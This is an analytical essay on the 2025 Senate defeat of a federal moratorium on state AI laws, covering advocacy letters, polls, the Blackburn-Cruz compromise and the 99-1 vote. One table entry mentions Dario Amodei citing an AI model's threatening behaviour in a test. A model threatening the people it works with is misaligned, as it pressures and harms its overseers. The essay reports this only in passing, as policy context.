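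| Common Sense Media, Encode and others | 21 May; 28 June | 77 groups, later more than 140 | Protecting children | No |
| State legislators | 3 June | 260 | States must be able to respond to new harms | Not among their main points |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | Early June | One House member | States' rights | Yes, as "Skynet" |
| Dario Amodei | 5 June | Anthropic's chief executive | AI is moving too fast, and there is no federal plan | Yes, through a model's threatening behaviour in a test |
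| AFL-CIO | 18 June | The federation and 32 national labor organizations | Surveillance, firing and job conditions | Not among the harms they listed |
| Logos & Sofia coalition | 23 June | 14 leaders and one organization | Human dignity, children, local self-government | No |
| Ron Johnson | June | One senator | States should experiment | No |
| Mike Davis | June | One activist | Censorship and the power of technology companies | No |
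| Heritage Foundation | June | The think tank | Abuses by technology companies, with no federal safeguards | No; it referred to "social and economic disruptions" |
| Republican governors | 27 June | 17 | States' power to protect their citizens | No |

Only Amodei based much of his argument on what advanced AI might do. The Demand Progress coalition mentioned catastrophic risk in one clause, and Greene alluded to it with a film reference. The attorneys general, legislators and governors, who had the most standing with Republican senators, did not raise it.

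The letters available to senators in late June contained a lot about deepfakes but almost nothing about frontier models. The signatories may still have cared about catastrophic risk, since people drafting a joint letter tend to keep to points that all the signatories accept. The members of Demand Progress' coalition wrote that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill.

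### What the safety advocates argued

The safety advocates had helped write or organize several of these letters, and they made the same arguments under their own names. Encode wrote about deepfake pornography and scams against the elderly in the statement that Democrats chose for the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, compared AI to social media. He said that social media's victims had relied on state governments for what little protection they had, and that the companies now wanted to strip the states of the power to protect people from AI.

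Americans for Responsible Innovation made similar arguments. When the 260 legislators wrote to Congress, the group's announcement mentioned consumer transparency and protections for artists (MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*). Its president, Brad Carson, added that there was "room for a debate" about preempting a targeted set of state laws if Congress passed a federal framework at the same time, so the group opposed this moratorium but not all preemption. When Cruz and Blackburn proposed a compromise at the end of June, the group objected again, on behalf of children and artists. It warned that a loophole would leave Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians' voices from AI imitation, exposed to the moratorium.

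So in public the safety advocates emphasized children, artists and the powers of the states. They needed Republican votes, and these topics gave them better examples. The moratorium would have suspended laws against deepfakes that were already in force, but in June 2025 no state had yet enacted a law mainly about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act was still awaiting the governor's signature. But the advocates would have issued the same press releases if they had thought catastrophic risk was a losing argument, so we cannot tell from the releases which reason they had.

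### What they did

The advocates mostly found other people to make their case. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation helped organize the legislators' letter, together with Common Sense Media, the Transparency Coalition and Mothers Against Media Addiction. In a Republican Senate, the signature of Brandon Guffey of South Carolina, the letter's leading Republican signatory, helped the advocates more than another statement from a safety group would have. Trump had praised Guffey a month earlier for supporting the Take It Down Act, a federal law against posting intimate images without consent.

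Jason Van Beek, a former aide to Thune, lobbied against the provision for the Future of Life Institute. The Alliance for Secure AI, a new safety group, launched in the first week of June. Transformer reported that the Center for AI Policy, an older group, shut down at about the same time for lack of money. The closure does not fit well with David Sacks's description of AI safety advocacy as a lavishly funded machine.

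Opposing groups also briefed people on the text as it changed. After Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband, they quickly warned that states that regulated AI might lose their existing BEAD grants. Axios reported that these warnings brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian. If that is right, the opponents helped bring about the narrower late-June version, which weakened the provision before the vote.

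The moratorium's supporters could afford more advertising than its opponents. American Edge, which Meta has backed with tens of millions of dollars, told Punchbowl News that it was spending seven figures on cable and digital ads for the moratorium, according to Obsolete. The opponents' best-documented efforts cost less. Issue One, a political reform nonprofit, organized meetings on Capitol Hill with its experts and former members of Congress, and says it mobilized more than 60,000 people against the provision. Common Sense Media promoted a petition that also had more than 60,000 signatures, so the two figures may count many of the same people. In *Stop the Big Tech Power Grab*, the Teamsters gave members an email to send to their senators about driverless vehicles, workplace surveillance and hiring. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organization, signed a letter from more than 130 groups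 on 30 June, the day before the vote.

### The polls

Two organizations that opposed the moratorium polled voters about it before the Senate voted. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, asked the more neutral question. On 18 June, it and the polling firm YouGov asked whether people supported or opposed a law from Congress "that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". The institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reports that, among 763 people who had voted in 2024, 55 percent were opposed, 18 percent were in favour and 27 percent were not sure. Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 points. Voters under 35 opposed it by more than seven to one, though they were only part of a fairly small sample.

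Common Sense Media commissioned the other poll from Echelon Insights, whose co-founder Kristen Soltis Anderson is a Republican pollster. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), released on 29 May, 59 percent of 1,022 voters opposed putting such a provision in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50 percent to 31. In the same poll, 81 percent agreed that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That statement includes the opponents' argument but not the supporters', so the 59 percent is a better measure of opinion.

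In the Echelon poll, 52 percent also said the provision made them less likely to support the budget bill. People readily say this when a pollster has just drawn their attention to a provision, so the result does not mean that many would have held it against a senator a year later. The institute itself wrote that Americans had been unaware of the moratorium when the House passed it.

Opinion held steady. In November 2025, when some Republicans wanted to add preemption to a military spending bill, a survey by the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov found 57 percent opposed to the proposal and 19 percent in favour. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) later gave the sample size as 1,000 and reported a similar result from a third survey, of 2,000 people in September.

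None of these headline results shows why people opposed the moratorium. The institute's June question gave no reasons for or against it. Common Sense Media asked at length about reasons, but it wrote the reasons itself, and almost all of them were about children. Ninety-three percent of voters told Echelon they were concerned about children seeing sexualized AI content online, and 70 percent agreed that Congress should not block state laws because doing so could weaken protections for children and teenagers.

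## How the Blackburn-Cruz compromise fell apart

On Sunday 29 June 2025, Ted Cruz won over Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's loudest Republican critic in the Senate, by offering a shorter pause with more exemptions. On Monday night Blackburn abandoned the deal and filed an amendment to delete the whole provision, which the Senate adopted 99-1 before dawn on Tuesday.

### What Blackburn wanted

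Blackburn wanted states to keep their laws protecting musicians and children until Congress passed federal ones. Her own state's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, lets recording artists sue over the commercial use of their voices, including AI imitations. In May she had reintroduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in Congress, with John Thune, the majority leader, as a co-sponsor (The Hill, *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*). The bill would make technology companies protect children from harmful material such as posts about eating disorders (Gross, 2025, *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'*).

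Besides cutting the moratorium from ten years to five, Cruz agreed to exempt several kinds of state law, including laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025) reported that Blackburn dropped her plan to strike the provision in return. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites Politico reporting that she agreed partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance KOSA.

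The pause still applied only to states that wanted a share of the new $500 million, so in principle Tennessee could have protected the ELVIS Act by turning the money down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025), Maria Cantwell's office still denied that states had a real choice, now arguing that the commerce secretary could refuse to approve the broadband plan of a state that declined the money.

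### Applying the five-year text to the ELVIS Act

At 9:55 on Sunday evening, Bullock and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI published a short analysis of the new text. They concluded that it would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about, because it exempted the listed laws only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Earlier versions had exempted generally applicable laws without this condition.

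Suppose a company sells an app that produces new songs in a living country singer's voice without her permission. Could Tennessee still enforce the ELVIS Act against that company after taking the federal money?

The Act was on the protected list because it concerns the use of a person's voice. If the burden condition applied only to the last item, common law, the Act was safe. Bullock and Arnold thought the condition applied to every item. They argued that the comma separating it from the list suggested this reading, and that it would make little sense to test only the common law, which is general and unlikely to burden AI in particular, while exempting statutes that legislators wrote with AI in mind. They admitted that courts have trouble with qualifiers at the end of a list. Their second argument is stronger because it does not depend on the comma, which is weak evidence anyway and does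 not appear in the copy of the clause in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*.

If the condition did apply, the Act had to pass the test. Bullock and Arnold expected it to fail, because it "almost exclusively" targets AI and AI companies would bear nearly all of its effects. That is too sweeping as a description of the whole Act. Manatt's *Tennessee's ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals' Voices* sets out three ways to break it:

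- using someone's name, photograph, voice or likeness for purposes such as advertising or fundraising without permission
- making someone's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that they have not authorized it
- distributing an algorithm, tool or service whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that they have not authorized it.

People can do the first two without AI, and Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act* reads the law as covering human imitators too. But the company with the app would mainly be liable for distributing the tool, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) describes that part of the Act as taking "direct aim at AI platforms". Tennessee could have replied that the burden was not undue, because the state could not protect singers' voices without it. The clause's reference to the law's broader purpose gave that reply some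 support. But the burden also had to be proportionate, and it probably wasn't if it fell almost entirely on AI companies. So a court might well have upheld most of the ELVIS Act and suspended the part that Tennessee wrote for AI.

Supporters of the moratorium disagreed. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the new wording only spelled out an existing exemption, and that opponents were using talk of loopholes to scare people. R Street instead expected states to disguise AI rules as general laws so that they would qualify for the exemption. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect were more likely to survive under the longer exemption, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

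Chilson has a point if we compare the new text with the old one. The old text did not mention voices or likenesses, so a court could easily have decided that a rule about voice-cloning tools was not "generally applicable." But R Street did not explain why the listed laws would survive the burden condition. And Blackburn had announced that the ELVIS Act and similar laws would be exempt, not just more likely to survive in court.

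For many other laws, the compromise looked worse than the text it replaced. The AFL-CIO pointed out that judges would now have to apply the burden test to common law too, including the rules on fraud, negligence and invasion of privacy.

### How the analysis spread on Monday

Advocacy groups picked up the analysis on Monday 30 June and took it to Senate leaders, according to Transformer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's warning about the ELVIS Act was essentially a two-sentence summary of it. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, made the same argument about laws against child sexual abuse material. A coalition of more than 130 organizations explained that the problem went beyond drafting, because states had passed many of these laws in response to harms from algorithms and AI, so the laws "burden AI systems by design".

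Blackburn had made the deal on behalf of musicians and children, but groups representing both rejected it. Songwriters of North America called the provision "far too tech industry-friendly". Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the text "without our input" and released it late at night, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. If Common Sense Media had endorsed the child-safety exemption, Blackburn would have had a good answer to her critics.

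Cantwell's office gathered about two dozen statements in a Senate Commerce Committee release, *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. The release reprinted the main passage of Bullock and Arnold's analysis. Although Cantwell is a Democrat, it also quoted remarks from Steve Bannon's show, in which Bannon and Mike Davis complained of a "'semi-truck sized' loophole". Neither the statements nor Bullock and Arnold's analysis mentioned catastrophic risk, and anyone who disliked the moratorium could use the analysis without taking a view on AI safety.

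Some critics made claims that the text didn't support. Cantwell called the provision "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Her office warned that it would affect thousands of pending lawsuits against social media companies. Her office and the 130-group coalition also said that states would have to prove their laws were not too burdensome, although the clause did not specify who had to prove what.

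### Bannon and Davis

According to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, in The Verge, Davis called Bannon at 8 a.m. on Monday to ask for the first hour of his show, *War Room*. Bannon had thought the matter was settled because Blackburn had agreed to the compromise. Davis told him the compromise was "actually worse than the original". By Davis's count, 3,000 people responded to their on-air appeal and contacted their senators 9,000 times.

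After Davis's appearance, Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone. He says he told her that his audience loved her and would make as many calls as she needed, and that she should not feel she had to compromise. That sounds more like an offer of political cover than a threat. By 2 pm a Republican-connected lobbyist had heard that Blackburn would try to strike the provision. At about 6 pm Bannon announced on his show that she had withdrawn from the deal, but a Republican aide told reporters that she was still in it.

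Davis was also trying to keep President Trump out of the fight. Trump had reportedly approved the five-year compromise over the weekend, and Cruz told the Senate that Trump supported it, according to Brodkin (2025), in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Davis told AP that he texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, despite pressure from David Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Cruz. Supporters of the moratorium hoped for a public endorsement, and a rumor spread that it would come at 1 am, but Trump never made one. Davis may have persuaded him to stay out, but Trump also wanted the whole budget bill by 4 July and had little to gain from arguing publicly with his own supporters over one provision.

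### Monday night

At 8 pm Blackburn confirmed that she no longer supported the compromise, saying the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". An hour later she filed her amendment to delete the provision, with Cantwell as co-sponsor, and Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, soon joined them. Cruz still sounded hopeful at about 10 pm, telling a reporter, "The night is young".

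When Thune listed the amendments still to come, he included the Blackburn-Cruz text, just ahead of Blackburn's new amendment (Congressional Record, 2025). Cruz then proposed the compromise in Blackburn's name and withdrew it, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). He told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" and blamed "outside interests" for its collapse, as quoted in Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). He then backed Blackburn's amendment, which the Senate passed 99-1 at around 4:30 am.

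Cruz's claim that the deal would have passed easily is doubtful. Gross reported that Josh Hawley, Ron Johnson and Jerry Moran of Kansas were likely to vote against the moratorium, and Nguyen counts Rand Paul as an opponent too. Those four Republicans and every Democrat could have struck the provision without Blackburn. The Hill said it was unclear whether the deal had satisfied Hawley and Johnson, so one of them might have voted to keep the moratorium. Still, Blackburn's reversal may have mattered less to the outcome than Cruz and Bannon suggested.

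### Why Blackburn changed her mind

Blackburn gave several reasons that cannot explain her reversal, because they were just as true on Sunday. On the Senate floor, she spoke of protecting governors, state legislators and attorneys general who had expressed concern. A week later, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators* (2025), she cited the ELVIS Act, similar laws in other states, and Congress's failure to pass KOSA. But the governors had written on Friday and the attorneys general in May. By Sunday, Tennessee's musicians already needed protection and Congress had already failed to pass KOSA. Her interests in Tennessee explain why she wanted exemptions, but something else must have changed between Sunday and Monday.

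By Monday evening Blackburn had heard that the exemptions might not work, and she was under much more pressure. The legal explanation fits her behavior well. Bullock and Arnold had found a flaw in the protections she had bargained for, and Axios reported that the opposition centered on the burden condition. Transformer concluded that she backed out only when it became clear that the deal did not cover child safety and artists' likenesses.

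The flaw alone does not explain why Blackburn abandoned the compromise, because she and Cruz could have deleted the burden condition or stated that it did not apply to the listed laws. But when Axios asked whether they were negotiating further changes, her spokesperson said she now supported removing the provision. By walking away, she also risked losing any help Cruz might have given her with KOSA. Perhaps she asked for a change and Cruz refused; she did say on the Senate floor that she regretted not reaching a compromise.

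Bannon's announcement at 6 pm, two hours before Blackburn's, shows that he knew what she was going to do, but not that he persuaded her. A change in her wording is better evidence of populist influence. On Sunday she said the exemptions would protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", but on Monday she said the provision could let Big Tech exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". The exemptions had never mentioned conservatives, but Davis had been arguing that the moratorium would help AI companies censor them. She may have adopted his point because it convinced her, or because she had already decided and wanted his audience's approval.

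Almost everyone who described these events had a reason to tell the story their own way. Bannon and Davis gain influence if senators believe they can reverse a vote in a day, and they are the only sources for their calls and for the number of people they mobilized. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her, but a senator would not want to appear to take orders from a podcaster. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that events "basically went down the way" Bannon and Davis described, but he then sent her an episode of their show, so his account is hardly independent confirmation. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, told AP that hostility to Big Tech was "the differentiating factor", which is a more comfortable explanation for him than bad drafting.

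The legal problem probably made Blackburn leave the deal, and Bannon and Davis probably made her more willing to kill the moratorium outright than to rewrite it. These pressures overlapped, because by Monday Bannon and Davis were also warning about a loophole that would hurt children and creators. It is unclear whether they got the argument from Bullock and Arnold, whether Blackburn read the analysis herself, or whether Cruz offered to fix the clause. If he did and she refused, pressure from the populists probably mattered more than the legal problem.

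## What the 99-1 count measures

The amendment that removed the moratorium read, in full, "Strike section 40012." It also deleted the $500 million that Cruz had attached to the moratorium. Communications Daily lists Susan Collins and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, as sponsors alongside Blackburn and Cantwell. The Congressional Record adds Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, and the Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Andy Kim, but does not show whether they signed on before or after the vote.

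The log of the Senate Press Gallery (2025) records Cruz speaking at 4:04 a.m. on 1 July, the vote opening at 4:09 and the result at 4:24. The 99-1 result was the most lopsided of the 43 recorded votes on the budget bill listed in the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025). Most of the 43 were close to party lines, and no other had more than 79 senators on the same side.

Many people took the 99-1 count as a direct measure of opposition to the moratorium. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said it showed "massive bipartisan opposition to letting AI companies run amok" (Perrigo and Chow, 2025, *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*). Loesel, a critic of state AI laws, thought a similar measure would be "dead on arrival" as a separate bill (2025, *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI*). That may be right, but a separate bill would normally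 need 60 votes to end debate, so it could fail even if most senators supported it.

Some senators who voted to strike the moratorium clearly didn't oppose the idea, contrary to what both readings assume. Cruz voted to strike his own provision days after warning that any Republican who did so would be handing "a massive gift to communist China", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Mike Rounds of South Dakota also voted to strike it, although he had said that he supported the policy and only doubted that it would survive the Byrd rule, according to IAPP's *Congressional pushback on proposed US state-level AI law moratorium increases*.

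### Tillis's vote

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. Observers have offered several explanations, none of which comes from Tillis.

The voting record does not quite fit the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's claim that Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle. At 1:53 a.m. every Republican, including Tillis, voted to waive budget rules for an amendment by John Kennedy of Louisiana on a tax deduction for home educators. That vote was on a motion, but the amendment could not survive without the waiver, and a senator opposed to all amendments would have had no reason to support it.

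Tillis, Collins and Rand Paul all voted against the budget bill at noon, but Collins and Paul had voted to strike the moratorium. Tillis had also announced that he would not run again, which he said gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit", as quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Perhaps he liked the moratorium and no longer had to worry about voters, though Mitch McConnell was also retiring and voted to strike the moratorium.

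Someone with knowledge of the matter told Perrigo and Chow that the vote, cast after 4 a.m., may have been a mistake. That may be the best explanation, and the vote doesn't support strong conclusions in either direction.

### Whether leaders arranged the result

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had supported the moratorium, argued that the 99-1 vote did not reflect how senators were actually divided. By his account, Blackburn's withdrawal threw the Republican conference into disorder a few hours before leaders needed it to pass the whole bill. Once leaders knew the moratorium was lost, they decided everyone should vote to remove it. They wanted a 100-0 vote, partly because nobody would mistake a unanimous result for the true division, but Tillis voted no. Chilson thought the real contest had been very close.

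Mowshowitz, who was glad to see the moratorium go, first explained the result as a preference cascade, in which people who had hidden an opinion because they thought few others shared it begin to voice it as they hear others do so, until a view that had looked rare looks universal. On this account, many Republicans had privately disliked the moratorium or found it embarrassing, and abandoned it as soon as it was safe. After reading Chilson, Mowshowitz revised his post and accepted that leaders had staged the near-unanimous vote. He still thought there had been something of a cascade beforehand, since opposition had to grow before the leaders would give up.

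If a cascade produced the extra votes, the senators who cast them had been hiding their opposition to the moratorium, but if leaders arranged the votes, those senators were hiding their support for it. The tally alone isn't enough to tell which happened, though the floor debate helps a little.

Chilson is probably wrong that Cruz asked for a unanimous recorded vote. According to the Congressional Record (2025), Cruz said that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested a voice vote, in which the presiding officer judges which side is louder and nobody records how each senator voted. The Senate had decided an amendment on unemployment payments that way half an hour earlier. Blackburn was the one who asked for a recorded vote. If leaders had planned a 100-0 roll call, Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, was not following the plan, and the 99-1 vote would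 not have happened without Blackburn's request.

The rest of Chilson's account could still be right. Leaders could have settled on a unanimous yes during the fifteen minutes of voting, or Republicans could have followed Cruz without instructions. Republicans also had good reason to stop fighting for the moratorium. Tillis and Paul had already announced that they would oppose the bill, which The Washington Times (2025) took to mean that the leaders could lose only one more Republican vote. The House had passed its version by a single vote, and Marjorie Taylor Greene was threatening to vote no if the bill came back with the moratorium in it, according to Obsolete. A Republican who wanted the moratorium could reasonably have voted to strike it to save the tax cuts.

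Chilson was on the losing side, so he had a reason to describe the defeat as narrow. But some of the winners also remembered the contest as close. James Steyer, the chief executive of Common Sense Media, said that hours before the vote "it looked like the moratorium might have survived", as quoted in Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Steyer also had a reason to make the victory sound dramatic. A count of the senators who had committed themselves before the roll call is better evidence.

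### The real division

Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats 47, counting two independents who sit with them. If every Democrat had voted to strike the moratorium, three Republicans joining them would have made the vote 50-50, and an amendment fails on a tie. Two other amendments failed 50-50 the same night, each one Republican vote short. Collins, Murkowski and Jerry Moran of Kansas joined the Democrats on an aviation safety amendment, and Collins, Murkowski and Paul joined them on an amendment to cut money from the White House budget office.

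So it matters a lot whether the moratorium had three Republican opponents or four. At about 10 p.m. on Monday, Diego Areas Munhoz, a reporter who had just spoken to Cruz, counted three likely Republican votes against it and said Cruz would have to prevent more defections or find a Democrat to help him. Mike Davis, the conservative activist, replied that there were more than three. The table lists the Republicans who had publicly signaled opposition before the vote or whom reporters had identified as likely opponents.

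| Republican senator | Date (2025) | Evidence of opposition | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley | 24 and 26 June | Vowed on Steve Bannon's podcast to remove the provision; reportedly signed the letter to Thune | Strong |
| Rand Paul | 26 June | Reportedly signed the letter to Thune | Fairly strong |
| Marsha Blackburn | 26 and 30 June | Delivered the letter; accepted a compromise on 29 June; filed the amendment to strike the next day | Strong by Monday night |
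| Susan Collins | 30 June | Co-sponsored the amendment | Strong |
| Ron Johnson | June | Said that states should experiment | Fairly strong |
| Jerry Moran | 30 June | Named by a reporter as a likely vote against the moratorium | Moderate |
| Lisa Murkowski | 30 June or 1 July | Co-sponsored the amendment, possibly after the vote | Moderate |
| Kevin Cramer | Late June | Expressed concerns, according to Obsolete | Weak |
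| Rick Scott | Late June | Expressed concerns, according to Obsolete | Weak |

The votes of Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Collins would have been just enough to strike the moratorium, 51-49. Johnson would have made it 52 votes, and Moran and Murkowski 54. If Cramer and Scott had also acted on their concerns, the total would have reached 56. The real division on Monday night was therefore probably between 51-49 and 56-44, most likely with around 53 votes to strike.

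The count of three is compatible with this estimate, because people were probably counting different things. The three Republicans Gross named earlier that day were Hawley, Johnson and Moran. Blackburn was publicly committed to the compromise until 8 p.m., and Collins joined the amendment after that. Adding those two gives five, and Paul makes six. If Areas Munhoz had already included Blackburn among his three, Cruz was one vote from losing when he said the night was young.

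The most important assumption behind this estimate is that all 47 Democrats would have voted to strike. They did in the end, but so did nearly everyone else, and on 27 June The Texas Tribune reported only that "most" Democrats appeared to be on board. At the low end of the range, one Democrat voting with Cruz would have saved the moratorium. The estimate also assumes that President Trump stayed quiet. A public endorsement at midnight might have brought back Johnson or Moran, though probably not Paul, who was already defying Trump on the whole bill.

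There could also have been more opponents than the table shows, because some Republican senators may have opposed the provision without saying so publicly. Axios reported that it met resistance from Republicans who valued their own states' AI laws or feared for their broadband grants, and seventeen Republican governors had asked for its removal. If there were five or six such senators, the number of opponents would be around 60. That would be a comfortable win and would support Mowshowitz's first account more than Chilson's, but it would still leave roughly 40 senators whose votes to strike did not reflect their views.

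The five-year compromise might have done better than the ten-year text. If Blackburn had kept supporting it, the opponents would have needed four of the other Republicans, and nobody knows whether the new exemptions would have satisfied Collins, Johnson or Moran. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, describes momentum behind the revised version before Blackburn left. T_W, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, also thought it could have passed narrowly. The opponents needed 51 votes to strike the moratorium. Without Blackburn's vote, the earlier estimate falls to between 50 and 55, or fewer if the exemptions had won over anyone else.

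At least one of the firmest opponents was open to a pause on state AI laws. Blackburn had proposed a two-year moratorium before she accepted a five-year one, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. She objected to the terms of this moratorium, so a future version with better protection for musicians and children could in principle win her vote, and perhaps others.

### Why nobody wanted to be on record

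So the tally is poor evidence that 99 senators opposed the moratorium, but better evidence of how they were willing to be seen voting. By 4 a.m. the provision was certain to fail, and a senator could have voted to keep it without affecting the outcome. The companies that had lobbied for it and the White House advisers who wanted it might have appreciated such a vote. Only Tillis voted to keep it, possibly by accident.

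Senators often cast losing votes to put their position on record. An hour earlier, Mike Lee of Utah had offered an amendment to end tax credits for wind and solar power. It lost 21-79, and Cruz, Blackburn, Hawley and Johnson were among the 21, evidently happy to be on record against green subsidies even in defeat. The moratorium had far stronger institutional backing than Lee's amendment. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* recounts that congressional leaders and the White House had at first supported it. Yet none of the moratorium's supporters seems to have wanted to be on record casting a losing vote for it.

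The comparison is imperfect because Lee asked for votes, while Cruz had given up and was asking his colleagues to let the amendment through. After that, a Republican who voted against the amendment would have been defending a moratorium that its own author had abandoned. Some of the 99 were surely just following Cruz, or wanted to get on to the next vote.

Cruz's remark is more direct evidence. He told the Senate that many of his colleagues would rather not vote, which suggests that they saw political risk in either choice. Voting to strike the moratorium might annoy the technology industry and the administration, while voting to keep it would put senators on record against their states' attorneys general and state laws on deepfakes and child safety. Blackburn's request for a roll call forced them to choose, and almost all of them voted to strike it. They seem to have believed that blocking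 state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them, would be hard to defend at home.

That belief concerns one rather extreme form of preemption, so we can infer little from it about how the same senators would vote if Congress offered a federal standard in exchange. Soon after the vote, Brett Guthrie, who had released the House text, promised to keep working for preemption, according to Inside Privacy. We also can't infer that any senator wanted a frontier-model law or worried about catastrophic risk, because a senator who thought AI safety advocates were cranks had the same reasons to avoid defending the moratorium as one who agreed with them.

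The near-unanimity also makes the vote a weak test of whether restricting the industry is politically dangerous. Cruz had told Republicans that striking the provision would surrender the AI race to China. If only four or five of them had voted to strike it, a primary opponent or an industry-funded group could have repeated that charge, and we could have seen whether it hurt them. But the charge was useless against them because Cruz himself voted to strike the provision.

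The large margin did make it very hard for Thune to put the moratorium back in a final package of amendments, as opponents had feared he would. He would have had to ask Republicans to reverse, within hours, a vote that nearly all of them had just cast on the record. The final package came up later that morning and passed 51-50, and the bill went back to the House without the moratorium.

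## Whether AI safety won, or only opponents of Big Tech

On the Monday before the vote, Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI policy newsletter Transformer, posted that the "AI safety ecosystem" kept "losing every single major policy fight". Less than a day later, the Senate rejected the moratorium 99-1. Hashim admitted that he had misjudged this fight, but he still doubted that AI safety advocates had won it.

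### The optimistic argument

A safety advocate could reason from the vote like this:

1. Safety advocates openly took part in the campaign against the moratorium.
2. Populist Republicans and children's advocates worked beside them.
3. Together they beat the White House and the largest technology companies.
4. If safety advocates or their position were toxic, partners would have kept away from them or the campaign would have lost.
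5. So neither the advocates nor their position is toxic.

Safety advocates took part openly. On behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie announced the letter from more than 130 groups in *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium*. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee printed a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation next to one from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety. But Democrats had little reason to avoid safety groups, since objections to those groups were supposed to come mostly from Republicans.

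Some partners worked more closely with safety groups than others. Encode and Common Sense Media wrote joint letters and organized legislators together. Bannon and Davis ran their own campaign, and Nguyen doesn't describe them planning anything with safety groups. Bannon told her that he opposed "completely unregulated AI driven by four people". One of the four was Dario Amodei, who had also spent June arguing against the moratorium.

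The vote was a smaller defeat for the White House than it sounds. Sacks and Lutnick pushed for the moratorium, but Trump never endorsed it publicly, and after the vote the White House told AP that he was "fully supportive" of the Senate's version of the bill. Technology companies did lose, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, said in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that he had not seen the industry suffer such a defeat in recent memory.

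The argument is weakest when it treats acceptance of the advocates as support for their position. Other groups might well have avoided Encode if they considered it toxic, so their willingness to sign alongside it is some evidence of its standing. But nobody asked them to endorse Encode's views on catastrophic risk. Common Sense Media, for example, could sign a letter about sexualized chatbots without deciding whether AI might kill everyone.

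### The skeptics

Hashim wrote that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the coalition-building of three safety groups, Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Law & AI. But he thought it better to see the result as a victory for "anti-tech groups".

His best evidence was Blackburn's deal with Cruz. She accepted it when she thought it protected children and musicians, and dropped it when she learned that it might not. The listed exemptions did not protect laws like New York's RAISE Act, so if Blackburn had cared about the states' power to regulate frontier models, she would have had a reason to refuse the deal on Sunday, before anyone found the flaw.

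Hashim had no obvious reason to play down a victory for groups like Americans for Responsible Innovation. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* discloses that the newsletter's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds that group.

Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion from the opponents' statements. He found that almost nobody had expressed concern about catastrophic or existential risk, though the podcaster Joe Rogan was an exception. The letters and statements from May and June largely support this. Mowshowitz was glad the moratorium had failed but disliked the debate, because one side had tried to block nearly every state rule, the other had worried about side effects on things like copyright, and neither had offered a plan for governing advanced AI.

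Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, thought hostility to Big Tech had decided the vote. AP traces much of that hostility to conservatives' belief that social media companies suppressed their speech during the pandemic and around elections. That complaint is unrelated to whether a future AI system could escape human control. Thierer later warned, in a remark reprinted by Transformer, that the populist movement was "hell-bent on destroying a digital technology sector".

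Some of the winners also described the vote as a win over Big Tech. Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* called it a "resounding defeat for Big Tech lobbyists" and a victory for consumer advocates, civil rights groups, state lawmakers and parents, but did not list safety advocates among the victors.

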